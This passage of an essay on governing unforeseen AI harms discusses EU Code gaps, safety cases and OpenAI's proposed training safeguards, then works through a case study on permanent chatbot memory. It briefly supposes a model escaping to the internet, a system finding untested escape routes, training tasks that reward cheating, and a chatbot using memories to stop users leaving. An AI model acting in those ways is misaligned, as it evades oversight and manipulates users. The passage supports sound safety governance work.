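Some harms that nobody has described will still be left out. A template for companies from METR (2025), which tests AI models, limits systemic risks to those that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm". Nobody at Cornell's personnel office in the 1970s would have foreseen a report of "sexual harassment" in those words, and a wrong that chatbots do could be just as hard to foresee today. The chapter also covers providers of models rather than of finished products. A provider has to consider software that others may foreseeably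 build around its model, but a small firm that builds a companion chatbot on somebody else's model makes no promises under the chapter.

Another gap is harm from many sources. Kasirzadeh (2024) complained in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that companies' own safety rules neglect catastrophes that several models cause together, or that one model causes only indirectly. Scenarios that each signatory writes for its own model leave out such harms too. If 500 small changes by competing companies together halve the number of calls people make to their friends, each company could truthfully report that its own model had almost no effect.

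### Safety cases

With a safety case, the developer has to argue that a system is safe, rather than a critic having to show that it is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

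A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A developer might claim, for example, that a model in training can't harm anyone outside the company, because it has no route to the internet and staff would notice and stop it if it found one. The developer could support the first of these smaller claims with the results of attempts to break out, and the second with those of unannounced drills. Critics can then say which piece of evidence they find weak.

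On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its guidelines include reviewing training tasks so that cheating earns no reward, attacking its own barriers to find gaps, keeping records that no agent can alter, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects something wrong.

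In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI's leaders have also suggested that every company should have to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They didn't say who would enforce this. They want to base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

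A good safety case can cover dangers that nobody can describe. For example, the claim "there is no route from this computer to the internet" covers every use that an escaped system might make of the internet, including uses we haven't thought of. But the developer can only test the routes that somebody has thought of, and a more capable system might find another.

OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express notes that they leave out deployment, both inside and outside the company. They would therefore not cover a slow change in how users make friends. That change also would not count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it also deals with harms below this level, but people don't measure lost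 friendships in dollars.

### Permanent memory for 100 million users

Suppose a company's companion chatbot has 100 million users, and the company deletes each conversation after a month. It could instead give the chatbot a permanent memory of everything a user says. A widower would no longer have to explain that his wife is dead. But thieves could steal the memories, and users might find it hard to leave a companion that knew them so well. A woman of thirty might keep confiding in a chatbot that still treats her as the unhappy teenager she used to be. The staff suspect there are other dangers they haven't thought of. An ethical risk analysis would also cover people who have no say in the decision, such as the widower's sister, whose divorce the chatbot would remember too.

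The worry that a chatbot's permanent memory could do unforeseen harm fails Hansson's tests, because forgetting could do unforeseen harm too. A chatbot that no longer knows about a user's suicide attempt might give him dangerous advice. The worry about theft passes, because without the new feature there would be no lasting collection of secrets to steal. (If the company were already secretly keeping everything, the worry would be a reason to delete the archive.) The criteria for taking a worry more seriously also apply. The feature is new, because the diaries people have kept for centuries couldn't reply. The memories would never expire, and friendships may depend partly on people forgetting each other's worst moments.

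The company can ignore the chance that permanent memory will change who marries whom and which children are born, because forgetting would also change these things in equally unpredictable ways. It can't dismiss the effect on friendship this way, because there are specific reasons to expect either outcome. The widower might see less of his neighbours because the chatbot remembers more about him than they do, or more of them because it reminds him of their birthdays. The company therefore faces complex cluelessness about friendship and needs evidence.

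Gardiner's conditions fit the case only partly. Security specialists know roughly how often companies lose data, so the company can treat theft as an ordinary risk. The unforeseen effects have no known probabilities, but nobody has shown that they include a realistic outcome too bad to accept. The gains matter little to a user who wants to avoid repeating himself, but perhaps a great deal to a man in the early stages of dementia. An official who thought the conditions held would keep the one-month limit if she also believed that a stolen archive was worse than anything forgetting could cause.

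Van de Poel would probably begin with a small group of volunteers, but it is unclear how much such a trial could reveal. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users suffers a serious breakdown each year without permanent memory, and that permanent memory raises this to 1.1 in 1,000. Among 100 million users, that would be 10,000 extra breakdowns a year. Researchers could look for this difference by comparing a group given permanent memory with an equally large group without it.

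| People in each group | Breakdowns expected without memory | Breakdowns expected with memory | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 11 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 110 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 59% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | Nearly 100% |

A trial of 10,000 people would help find common problems, but it would almost certainly miss this one. By the time the researchers had a better than even chance of detecting it, about 100 people would have had a breakdown because of the trial. Hansson's rule of thumb is that population studies can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if the increase is about a tenth or more, so detection is unlikely to be easier in practice than in this example. The researchers would also miss any effect that takes ten years to appear.

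Stopping the trial might hurt people too. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly stopped its chatbots from having erotic conversations, and many users reported something like grief. The company in our example could delete the AI's memories of a volunteer in a second, but the volunteer might feel that it had deleted a friend. The company should warn people of this risk before they join, and keep the first group small even though it will learn less from a small group.

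The company would have to consider a scenario in which the chatbot uses what it remembers to stop a user from leaving, but only if it had signed the EU Code and had built its own advanced model rather than bought one. OpenAI's guidelines wouldn't apply, because memory is a question of deployment. The company could still borrow the idea of a safety case and write one for the claim that adults who use permanent memory for a year keep their friends and can leave the chatbot when they want to, though it would soon find that it had no evidence about whether they keep their friends.

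Hansson's last step is to look back on the decision from several possible futures. If thieves had stolen everybody's secrets by 2036, the staff could hardly defend having switched permanent memory on for 100 million people at once, because they had known that a theft was possible and could have started with fewer. If permanent memory had turned out to help people with dementia, they could hardly defend having refused even to try it. They could defend a small trial in both futures, provided it was voluntary, users could erase what they liked, and outside researchers published the results.

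None of these methods supports giving everyone permanent memory immediately, since the company would gain only time over a gradual release. They differ on what should happen after a successful two-year trial. Van de Poel's approach would allow the company to expand in stages and continue monitoring. Someone who gives more weight to Hansson's criterion about time would object that a two-year trial can't show what will happen in year fifteen, and would let memories expire after a year unless the user renews them. An official who follows maximin might reject both options, because even one year of secrets from 100 million people is worth stealing. Letting memories expire seems the best compromise, because it keeps most of the benefit and makes mistakes easier to undo.

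The widower's sister still hasn't agreed to anything. The company could promise to forget what its users have said about anybody who asks, but to do that for her, it would have to search 100 million people's private conversations for her name.
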